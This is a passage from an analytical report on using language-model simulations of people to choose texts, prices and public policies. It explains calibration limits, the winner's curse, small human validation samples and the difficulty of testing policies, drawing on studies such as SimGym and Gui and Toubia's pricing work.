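Calibration can completely remove the shared error a and the stretching k from the earlier formula for a text's score, but it can't remove b, the overrating of a feature such as guilt, because that error violates surrogacy. Two texts with the same score will perform differently with people if one contains more guilt. If a guilt-laden text outscores a better plain one, any calibration that turns higher scores into higher forecasts will keep it ahead. The department could add the amount of guilt to X, but only if it already suspected guilt and its archive contained texts with different amounts of it.

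Past tests can show that surrogacy is false, but they can't show that it holds for a new kind of text. Persson and colleagues consider surrogacy more plausible for a model trained on the results of similar treatments than for a general model. Spotify describes the Upworthy headlines as a near-ideal case, because the outcome is a simple click, the headlines resemble one another, and models have been trained on a great deal of text about what makes people click.

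### Calibrating the winner of a long search

If the simulator's errors are purely regressional, calibration gives the right forecast even for the winner, because choosing a text for its high score doesn't change the human result to expect from that score. Calibration then has the same effect as multiplying the winner's lead by r².

A strong search undermines this by going beyond the archive. Suppose the department has human results for M old texts and scores n new ones of the same kind. The chance that the winner scores higher than every text in the archive is

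n / (n + M).

If old and new texts are drawn the same way and there are 100 old texts with human data, the chance that the best-scoring new text scores above all of them is 20% for a search of 25 texts and 91% for a search of 1,000. A tree-based method forecasts roughly the same result for every text above the old range as for the best-scoring old texts, so it can't tell the leading candidates apart. A straight-line fit continues its trend beyond that range, even if the real relationship has turned downwards.

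Training the writing model on the score can also change what kind of text gets a given score, so scores from before and after training are no longer comparable, even though their range is the same. For example, a clear reminder with the clinic's address might have scored 9 before training, while a reminder full of phrases copied from the profiles might score 9 afterward.

Persson and colleagues derive a limit on how far off the result can be when the old and new data overlap poorly. In the Upworthy archive, early and late tests shared only about 18% of their distribution, and the limit was 3.3. This is uninformative, because click rates lie between 0 and 1 and the error can't exceed 1. The actual error was at most 0.013 percentage points. One reason is that click rates had shifted over time for both headlines in a pair, so the shift cancelled out. A text chosen by a search has less of this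 protection, because the search selects for whatever raises one text's score above the others.

### An accurate average can hide a poor ranking

The Upworthy result concerns an average over 417 tests. A rule that predicts 0.116 points fewer clicks for any question, and ignores everything else about the headline, would match that average exactly but could not choose between two questions or between two statements.

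Always choosing a statement over a question would often pick the wrong headline. The standard error of the human effect implies that the measured difference varied from test to test with a standard deviation of about 0.49 points, roughly four times the average. If those differences were normally distributed, the statement would get more clicks in about 59% of tests. Persson and colleagues did not test how often the model's preferred headline won, so their study does not show whether the model chooses well.

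### Agents that browse or judge web pages

Directional accuracy is the share of tests in which the simulator favours the same version as people did. This is closer to what someone choosing between versions needs to know. Several teams have measured it for web pages, and some of the simulators open the page in a browser and act as shoppers.

*AgentA/B* (2025) describes an early system of this kind. Persson and colleagues report that it was demonstrated with 1,000 agents on Amazon's website. Two papers from the shop platform Shopify provide accuracy rates, which a single case study can't. In *SimGym* (2026), Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues built shopper profiles from each shop's own visitor records and sent 600 agents through the old and new designs of 20 shops. The agents' add-to-cart rate (how often a visit led to a product in the basket) moved in the same direction as the human rate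 in 69% of shops. The team measured the human change by comparing visits before and after each shop changed its design, so visitors were not randomly assigned to a design. They tried to exclude shops where prices or promotions had also changed.

A later *SimGym* paper (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) used real A/B tests in 50 shops and let the agents see screenshots. Accuracy was 77% (95% interval 66 to 87%), and the correlation between simulated and human changes was 0.55. Under the normal model, that correlation implies an accuracy of about 69% if the changes are centred on zero, so the true accuracy may be somewhat below 77%.

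*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, a paper from Amazon, showed agents pictures of two versions and asked them to rate both. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, also from Amazon, Hut and Masoero (2026) paired each of 1,000 agents with a real customer from the original experiment and simulated 67 marketing tests.

| What the tests compared | Tests | Directional accuracy | A baseline to beat |
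|---|---|---|---|
| Shop designs, before and after a change | 20 | 69% | 62%, with profiles from similar shops |
| Shop designs, randomised | 50 | 77% | 51%, with only a product to look for |
| Amazon designs, clicks | 20 | 75% | 45%, with no profile |
| Amazon designs, subscriptions | 20 | 80% | 65%, with no profile |
| Marketing material, clicks | 67 | 70% | 57%, always predicting that the new version wins |

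The last baseline is the most informative because it requires no model. Neither SimGym paper gives the equivalent figure, so we can't tell how close to 77% a merchant could have come by always picking the new design. According to the Amazon persona study, *SimAB* (Rieder, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reached 67% on 47 tests with invented profiles.

The persona study's figures are probably too favourable for two reasons. The researchers left out tests with unclear human results, leaving 40 of more than 90 candidates. They also tried four ways of asking the question and reported the best one on the same 40 tests, so its score may be partly luck (the winner's curse). With that format, accuracy over both kinds of test was 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 70% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 60% for the larger Claude Opus 4.5. Averaged over all three models and all four formats, it was 61%. With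 profiles reduced to demographic facts, like those in the flu example, accuracy was 65% on the click tests and only 30% on the subscription tests.

Hut and Masoero are much more cautious about their own 70% accuracy, which is only nine more correct predictions out of 67 than always predicting a win would give. They also estimate that repeating the human experiments would reproduce the recorded direction only 69% of the time, because most effects were small and noisy. Even a forecaster who knew every true effect would match at most about 81% of the recorded directions. Establishing whether the simulator has any skill would require a larger set of tests with clearer effects.

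Their agents also reacted far too strongly to changes. To correct this, Hut and Masoero simulated the customers' behaviour before the experiment, when nobody had seen the new version, and fitted a function f from simulated to real clicks. On 16 tests, this reduced the squared error about 77-fold. The improvement sounds better than it is. If agents answer only yes or no, the corrected effect is simply

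(f(yes) − f(no)) × the raw effect,

so the correction shrinks every agent's response in a test by the same factor and leaves the preferred version unchanged. Since the real effects were small, a forecast of zero for every test might have had a small error too, and the paper does not report that comparison.

All these scores come from comparisons between two versions that a company had already decided to try. Li and colleagues and Castelo and colleagues both suggest using SimGym inside an automatic search that proposes page designs and keeps the best, but their tests don't show how well it would perform in such a search. In the first study, 8.5% of the agents whose behaviour differed between two designs had become stuck in a loop, so a search might favour pages that are easy for agents to navigate, regardless of what shoppers think of them. Li and colleagues also warn that automated design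 could encourage manipulative pages.

### Adding a small human sample

Calibration relies on the assumptions of surrogacy and comparability because it applies old human results to a new text. The department needs neither assumption if some people read the new text. In a mixed-subjects design, a researcher collects answers from a small group of people and a large number of simulated respondents, then combines them. The standard method for combining them is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Persson and colleagues recommend this kind of correction when a human pilot is available.

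Suppose n residents read text 14 and give an average answer of Ȳ. The department also simulates those same residents, with an average of f̄, and a much larger set of profiles from the same population, with an average of F. The estimate for the whole population is

Ȳ + λ × (F − f̄),

where λ sets how much weight the simulation gets. If the residents average 55, their simulated counterparts 61.5 and the larger set 61, then with λ = 1 the estimate is 55 + (61 − 61.5) = 54.5. The simulation serves only to show that the residents in the sample were slightly more favourable than the population. If the simulator overrates text 14 by 6 points for everyone, F and f̄ rise equally and the error disappears. This works for extremal errors as well as ordinary ones.

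The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the simulator is, provided that the text and λ are fixed in advance, the residents are a random sample of the population the profiles represent, and the simulator hasn't learned from the residents' answers. Under these conditions, a 95% confidence interval covers the true value about 95% of the time in large samples. To estimate an effect, the department calculates the same estimate for the control group and subtracts it from the first.

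A better simulator makes the estimate more precise. With a very large set of profiles and the best λ, the variance is

(1 − ρ²) × Var(Y) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between what individual people answer and what their simulated counterparts answer to the same text. At ρ = 0.3, the department needs 9% fewer people for the same precision, and at ρ = 0.5 it needs 25% fewer. A profile with only age, sex, education and income may not even reach 0.3 for a decision such as getting vaccinated. The saving also depends on predicting differences between people, so a simulator that ranks texts well may save almost nothing.

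### Choosing and measuring on the same people

The guarantee covers a text chosen before the human answers arrive. It does not hold if the department calculates this estimate for all 25 texts and reports the highest.

Suppose a different group of 400 residents reads each of the 25 texts, their answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, and ρ is 0.3. Each estimate then has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the texts' real effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will appear to be 4.8 points better than the average text, but its real advantage will be 3.2 points. The winner's curse returns because the winner is chosen for having the highest estimate, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

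Picking the winner also makes its 95% confidence interval less reliable. If all 25 texts were equally good, each interval would have a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true value. The winner's interval would therefore include the true value with probability 0.975²⁵, or 53%, instead of 95%.

Choosing this way is still sensible, since a real advantage of 3.2 points is well above the 1.8 expected from the simulator alone at r = 0.47. But the department can't use the same answers to report how good its choice was. It also can't use them to select a prompt, a model or a calibration method and then quote the best one's accuracy on those same answers.

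### A fresh test with three groups

The remedy is to choose first and then measure on new people. The department fixes the winning text, the outcome and the method of analysis, and assigns residents who took no part in the earlier work to three groups at random:

1. Everyone in the first group receives the winner.
2. Each person in the second group receives one of the 25 candidates, drawn at random for that person.
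3. The third group receives no text.

The first two groups measure the edge, as in the two-group test. The third group makes it possible to measure the winner's effect on people, which the department needs for ordering doses. Without the third group, the department would not notice if all 25 texts were useless. The outcome should be recorded vaccinations instead of stated intentions.

If the winner came from several rounds of rewriting, the second group should receive first drafts, because texts in the final round have already been through most of the selection.

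Simulated answers can make this test more precise without biasing it. In the second group, each person's simulated counterpart reads the text that person received, and the department applies the combined estimator to each group separately. The second group also provides human results for ordinary candidates, which can improve the next calibration. One campaign would give only a rough estimate of the slope between score and human effect. In the flu example, the slope would be 0.22, with a standard error of about 0.14.

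Persson and colleagues describe the size of a human pilot as a trade-off. If n people take part at a cost of c each, and N people will receive the chosen version, the expected loss is

n × c + N × ℓ × Pr(the estimate is off by more than κ),

where ℓ is the loss per person from a wrong decision and κ is the smallest error that matters. The formula is rough, because an estimate can be far off and still favour the right version. But it correctly implies that a pilot is worth more when many people will receive the text, when a mistake is costly and when the text is unlike earlier ones.

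In the flu example, the first two groups have about 11,700 people each and the third has 2,700. If the winner is as good as hoped, about 320 fewer people get vaccinated than if everyone in the test had received it. In a city of 500,000, sending the remaining residents a text that is 1 percentage point worse than a random candidate would mean nearly 5,000 fewer vaccinations. Leaving aside the cost of running the test and the delay, the test is worth doing if the chance that the winner is this bad is more than about one in fifteen. A department that has used the simulator to search 1,000 new texts has little reason to believe that the chance is lower.

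## Prices and policies chosen on simulated populations

A price is one of the simplest policies to choose by simulation, because it is a single number and researchers can check it by offering different people different prices. Few governments can test a tax schedule on a random sample of residents. Researchers can therefore see more clearly with prices than with taxes what can go wrong when a search moves away from the current policy.

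### Simulated demand for 40 groceries

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, compared simulated and real demand for 40 products, from Coca-Cola to cat food. They tested 11 prices for each product, from zero to twice its regular price on Walmart's website. About 1,000 Americans saw every product once, each at a random price, and said whether they would buy it. GPT-4o-mini answered the same question 50 times for each product and price, playing a customer who saw only that price.

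Demand among people fell as the price rose, but demand among simulated customers rose at first and then fell, even when the price of zero is excluded. One reason is the confounding described earlier, in which changing the text also changes the simulated reader. A higher price also raised the model's estimates of what the product had cost last time, what competing products cost and how long the product would keep.

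Wherever demand rises with price, revenue rises too, so a seller who searched this curve for the most profitable price would never choose one on its rising part.

Adding demographic details to the prompt improved the simulated demand curve on average but did not fully repair it. Adding a competitor's price created a new problem. When the prompt for a 12-pack of Coca-Cola mentioned a rival at $8.26, simulated customers bought the Coca-Cola at any price up to $8.26 and refused it above that. Revenue is then highest at exactly $8.26, so a search for the best price would return the number the researchers had typed into the prompt.

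Adding detail to the profiles reduced error at first, then increased it. Gui and Toubia repeated the pricing study on a panel of people with detailed profiles. With 14 demographic facts in each profile, the simulated share who would buy was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Adding a score for how easily each person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points, but it rose again to 19.3 points as they added measures such as risk aversion, financial literacy and personality. They suspect that the model gives too much weight to anything the prompt mentions. Without human results, a seller would not know when to stop adding details.

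Their preferred remedy is to tell the model that the experiment draws prices at random, and from what range. This reduced the error for every GPT model they tried, by anywhere from 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 53 points to 40, which is still very poor. The original simulation did worse than a forecast of 50% for every product and price, which could never be off by more than 50 points.

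The new prompt also changed the model's role. The original told the model to be a customer, while the new one told it to be an expert predicting customers' answers. Chen and colleagues found that a similar switch from role-play to prediction changed models' judgments of arguments, so some of the improvement may have come from the new role.

Training on human answers helped much more. Gui and Toubia fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The error was 13.4 points when neither the training nor the test prompts mentioned the random prices, and 11.3 when both did. Adding irrelevant Amazon purchase records to the training data raised the first error to 23.3 but the second only to 12.0. When only the test prompts mentioned the random prices, the error was 12.6, so most of the protection came from the test prompts.

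These are errors in predicted demand, and Gui and Toubia did not test whether the simulation would choose a good price. Their data would allow a rough test, since about 90 people answered at each price for each product. The test would take the price with the highest simulated revenue for each product and calculate the revenue implied by people's answers at that price. The fair baseline for measuring the simulation's edge would be the average revenue across all 11 prices, although a shop would care more about beating its regular price.

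### Accurate at today's price and wrong at the next

A search for the best price can go wrong even when the simulation matches current sales exactly. Suppose the share of visitors who buy at price p is 1 − 0.1p, but the simulator predicts 0.7 − 0.04p. At today's price of 5, both formulas give 50%, so revenue is 2.5 per visitor.

The search maximises simulated revenue, p × (0.7 − 0.04p). The slope is 0.7 − 0.08p, which is zero at p = 8.75. At that price, the simulator predicts that 35% of visitors will buy, for a revenue of 3.06. In fact 12.5% buy, and the shop earns 1.09, less than half of what it earned at today's price, which was already the best one.

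| Price | Predicted revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5.50 | 2.64 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| 7 | 2.94 | 2.10 |
| 8.75 | 3.06 | 1.09 |

If the price rises by x, the prediction is too high by 0.3x + 0.06x², so the error grows faster than the distance from today's price. The example has no noise, so a larger simulated audience would give the same answer. Even at today's price of 5, the simulator is wrong about how strongly people react to a price change, but current sales don't reveal this because they show only how many people buy at that price.

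The shop could discover this by testing the new price on about 30 visitors, which would give it an 80% chance of detecting that purchases at 8.75 fall short of the predicted 35%. At a price of 6, it would need about 530 visitors for the same chance, because the prediction there is off by only 6 points. But a mistake at 6 costs much less, so the shop could change the price in small steps and compare predicted with actual sales at each one.

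Simulations can also make the opposite mistake. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites evidence that simulated survey answers can match broad averages but vary too little. In the example, suppose the most that real customers will pay is spread evenly from 0 to 10, but the simulated customers' limits run only from 2.5 to 7.5. The average limit is still 5, and half of the customers still buy at today's price. But simulated demand changes too sharply with price, so the search chooses 3.75. The simulation predicts revenue of 2.81 at that price, but the shop earns 2.34. A seller therefore can't correct for the problem by always charging slightly less than the simulator recommends.

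### Policy gains that exist only in the model

This kind of failure can happen even with data from a randomised experiment. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* gives a mathematical example in which a treatment's strength ranges from 0 to 1. The outcome rises steadily to 1 at a strength of 0.99, then drops to zero at full strength. An analyst who assigns strengths at random and fits a straight line through the origin gets a slope of 0.995. The line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, because only 1% of the observations lie beyond the peak. The line is highest at full strength, so the analyst chooses that treatment and expects an outcome of 0.995, but the true outcome is zero.

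The paper's larger demonstration simulates refugee resettlement. Agencies decide which city each refugee goes to, and researchers have proposed basing those decisions on predictions of who will find work where. The simulation has 43 cities with a fixed number of places. Each simulated refugee's chance of finding work is the average of a personal part and a city part. If two refugees swap cities, one's chance rises by exactly as much as the other's falls, so no assignment can raise the expected employment rate.

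The researchers trained predictive models on 33,000 such refugees, whom they had assigned to cities at random, and used the models to place 1,000 new ones. All three types of model predicted gains. One type, which combines many small decision trees and was used in an influential 2018 study of refugee matching, predicted a gain of about 60%.

The paper attributes that figure mainly to the instability of the trees, which is closer to the ordinary winner's curse, rather than to a model with the wrong form. The false gain from the misspecified model, a form of logistic regression, was smaller, but it did not shrink when models trained on resampled data evaluated the same assignment.

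The paper surveyed 55 articles in the journal *Management Science* that used an estimated model to choose a policy and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 also used a model to calculate the improvement, including 35 that used the same model for both steps.

Old randomised data can provide a better check. An evaluator counts only the refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely. This avoids the model's errors but leaves few people to count. The health department could do the same if a simulator chose a text for each resident individually, but in an old trial of 25 texts, only about one resident in 25 would have received the text chosen for them.

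*Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), by the 2018 team and others, applies such checks to the real data. The actual employment rate was 33.7%, and the original method predicted that the algorithm's placements would raise it by 13.2 percentage points. Counting only actual placements that matched the algorithm's choice gave an estimated gain of 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 28.8. A method that corrects the model's predictions with actual outcomes gave 9.6 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 23.6.

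Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not produce the original gains. The central estimates support this conclusion, and several other versions of the analysis had intervals entirely above zero. But the intervals are wide, and the two just given allow for anything from no gain to nearly twice the original estimate or more. The synthetic example shows that the original method can report a large gain where none exists, but the gain in the actual programme could still be real.

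### Taxes, vaccination and social media rules

Researchers have also used simulated populations to choose policies. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched for income tax rates. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to reduce vaccine hesitancy. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the rules for what people see on a social media platform.

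| Study | Policies considered | Score | Search | Human data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karten and colleagues | Tax rates in three or seven income brackets | Total well-being of simulated workers, weighted towards low incomes | A language model changes the rates each simulated year, after seeing how earlier rates scored | Incomes and demographics from a US census survey |
| Hou and colleagues | Payments, community ambassadors or mandates, each weak or strong | Fall in simulated vaccine hesitancy, compared with no policy | None beyond comparing the six policies | Demographics and the initial hesitancy rate from a US survey |
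| Huang and colleagues | What the platform recommends, and how widely each user's posts spread | Success at goals such as more contact between opposing camps | A learning algorithm tries settings and favours those that score well | Past behaviour of users on X and Weibo |

Neither Karten and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues tested a winning policy on a human sample, so their results can't show whether it would work any better with real people than the alternatives. Huang and colleagues trained their simulated users on real behaviour, but they used those simulated users' reactions to guide their search for rules.

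In the tax study, up to 100 simulated workers chose how many hours to work. With seven brackets, the language model's rates scored 93% higher than the actual US rates, and a search of nearby rates found some that scored 114% higher. The paper also compares the language model's rates twice with rates labeled as based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for optimal taxes. The rates labeled as Saez's scored higher both times, despite the improvement over his formula claimed in the abstract.

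The formula shows which human fact the study most needed to check:

best rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

Here G is how much society values an extra dollar for the taxpayers concerned, relative to an extra dollar for an average person, and a describes how incomes are spread. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. Suppose G is 0.2, a is 2 and the true e is 0.25. The best rate is 0.8/1.3, or about 62%. If simulated workers react only 40% as strongly, like the simulated customers in the first price example, e is 0.1 and the best rate appears to be 80%.

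Karten and colleagues matched the income distribution closely to census data, but they did not check how workers' hours respond to taxes. A good match at today's tax rates leaves e unknown, just as current sales did in the price example.

The score also depended on the workers' opinions. In the seven-bracket version, a language model judged whether each worker was satisfied with the taxes, and an unsatisfied worker lost a fixed amount of well-being. One worker was described in the profile as an entrepreneur who felt that higher taxes punished success. Some of the 93% gain may therefore have come from tax rates that suited opinions written into the profiles, rather than from improvements in the workers' incomes or hours.

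Hou and colleagues simulated 100 residents over about 20 weeks. Each week, the residents read news, posts by other residents and the current vaccination policy, then gave probabilities for four answers, from "definitely not" to "definitely" getting vaccinated. The researchers adjusted these probabilities to bring initial hesitancy close to the 45% found in the survey. With an adjustment setting T, each probability P becomes

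P^(1/T) / (the sum of P^(1/T) over the four answers).

Suppose a resident gives the four answers probabilities of 10%, 10%, 35% and 45%. The first two count as hesitancy, which is therefore 20%. Adjusting the probabilities with T = 2 raises it to 33%. If a policy changes the original probabilities to 5%, 5%, 35% and 55%, hesitancy falls by 10 points without the adjustment and by about 8 points with it. Matching the starting level therefore also changes the policy's estimated effect, even though the adjustment used no data on real policy effects.

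Strong policies generally reduced simulated hesitancy more than weak ones, as most people would expect without a simulation. A health department would need answers to harder questions, such as whether a $50 payment reduces hesitancy more than a team of community ambassadors does. Hou and colleagues state that their results are not definitive policy guidance.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (2026) describes a public website that simulates residents' attitudes to a policy, writes a report and uses the findings to revise the policy for another round. Each round adds optimisation pressure, as a model's repeated rewrites of the flu text did. According to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), most earlier work on simulating behaviour with language models was not calibrated against observational data.

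### Why policies are harder to check than messages

One resident's reaction to a flu text usually has little effect on other residents, so a department can randomise individuals. But many policies work partly through other people. In the tax simulation, workers share the revenue equally, so each worker's income depends on everyone else's hours. In the vaccination simulation, residents read one another's posts. If half the residents of a real town received such a policy, it would also affect the other half, and comparing the two halves would misestimate its effect.

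Experimenters can randomise whole towns instead, but they then need many more people. With m people from each town, and a share ρ of the variation in outcomes due to differences between towns, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 1,000 people per town and ρ = 0.02, this factor is about 21. The earlier test of the winning flu text needed about 11,700 people per group. Testing a policy with an advantage of the same size would take about 245,000 people, or 245 towns, per group.

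People also adapt over time. The simulated workers finished adjusting their hours about 120 simulated days after a tax change. Real workers may take years to retrain, move or find ways to reduce their taxes. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that their workers have fixed skills and respond immediately. The economist Robert Lucas argued more generally in 1976 that relationships observed under one policy may change under another because people change their plans. A short human trial could also miss these slower adjustments.

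The third difficulty is a shortage of past trials. Upworthy's archive contains thousands of headline tests, but no government has randomised thousands of tax schedules. Suppose a ministry finds ten comparable past policies, and their simulated effects correlate with their real effects at 0.47. The 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.85, so the ministry could not tell a useless simulator from an excellent one. Calibration also assumes that the new policy is comparable to the past ones, which is a less safe assumption if it is unlike any of the ten.

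Huang and colleagues argue that live tests on a platform reveal harm only after it has begun, and that some of the harm may be irreversible. This is a good reason to simulate a rule first, but a platform that then adopts the rule without a live test exposes all its users to the same risk.

Parts of a policy are often easier to test than the whole. A health department could offer randomly chosen residents $10 or $50 and check whether the simulator correctly predicts the difference in vaccination rates. A ministry could run the simulator on an old tax change and compare the predicted change in hours worked with the recorded one. Either test could reveal that the simulated people react far too weakly, though neither would validate a winning policy that combined several new rules.

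Policymakers can also use simulations for purposes other than choosing the best policy. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a design project in emergency preparedness. The participants first checked the simulations against everyday situations, then used them to draw out staff's unwritten knowledge, and gradually began using them for training and operational planning. Even an unrealistic simulation can help draw out what staff know, for example if a simulated crowd's odd behavior prompts someone to mention a locked exit.
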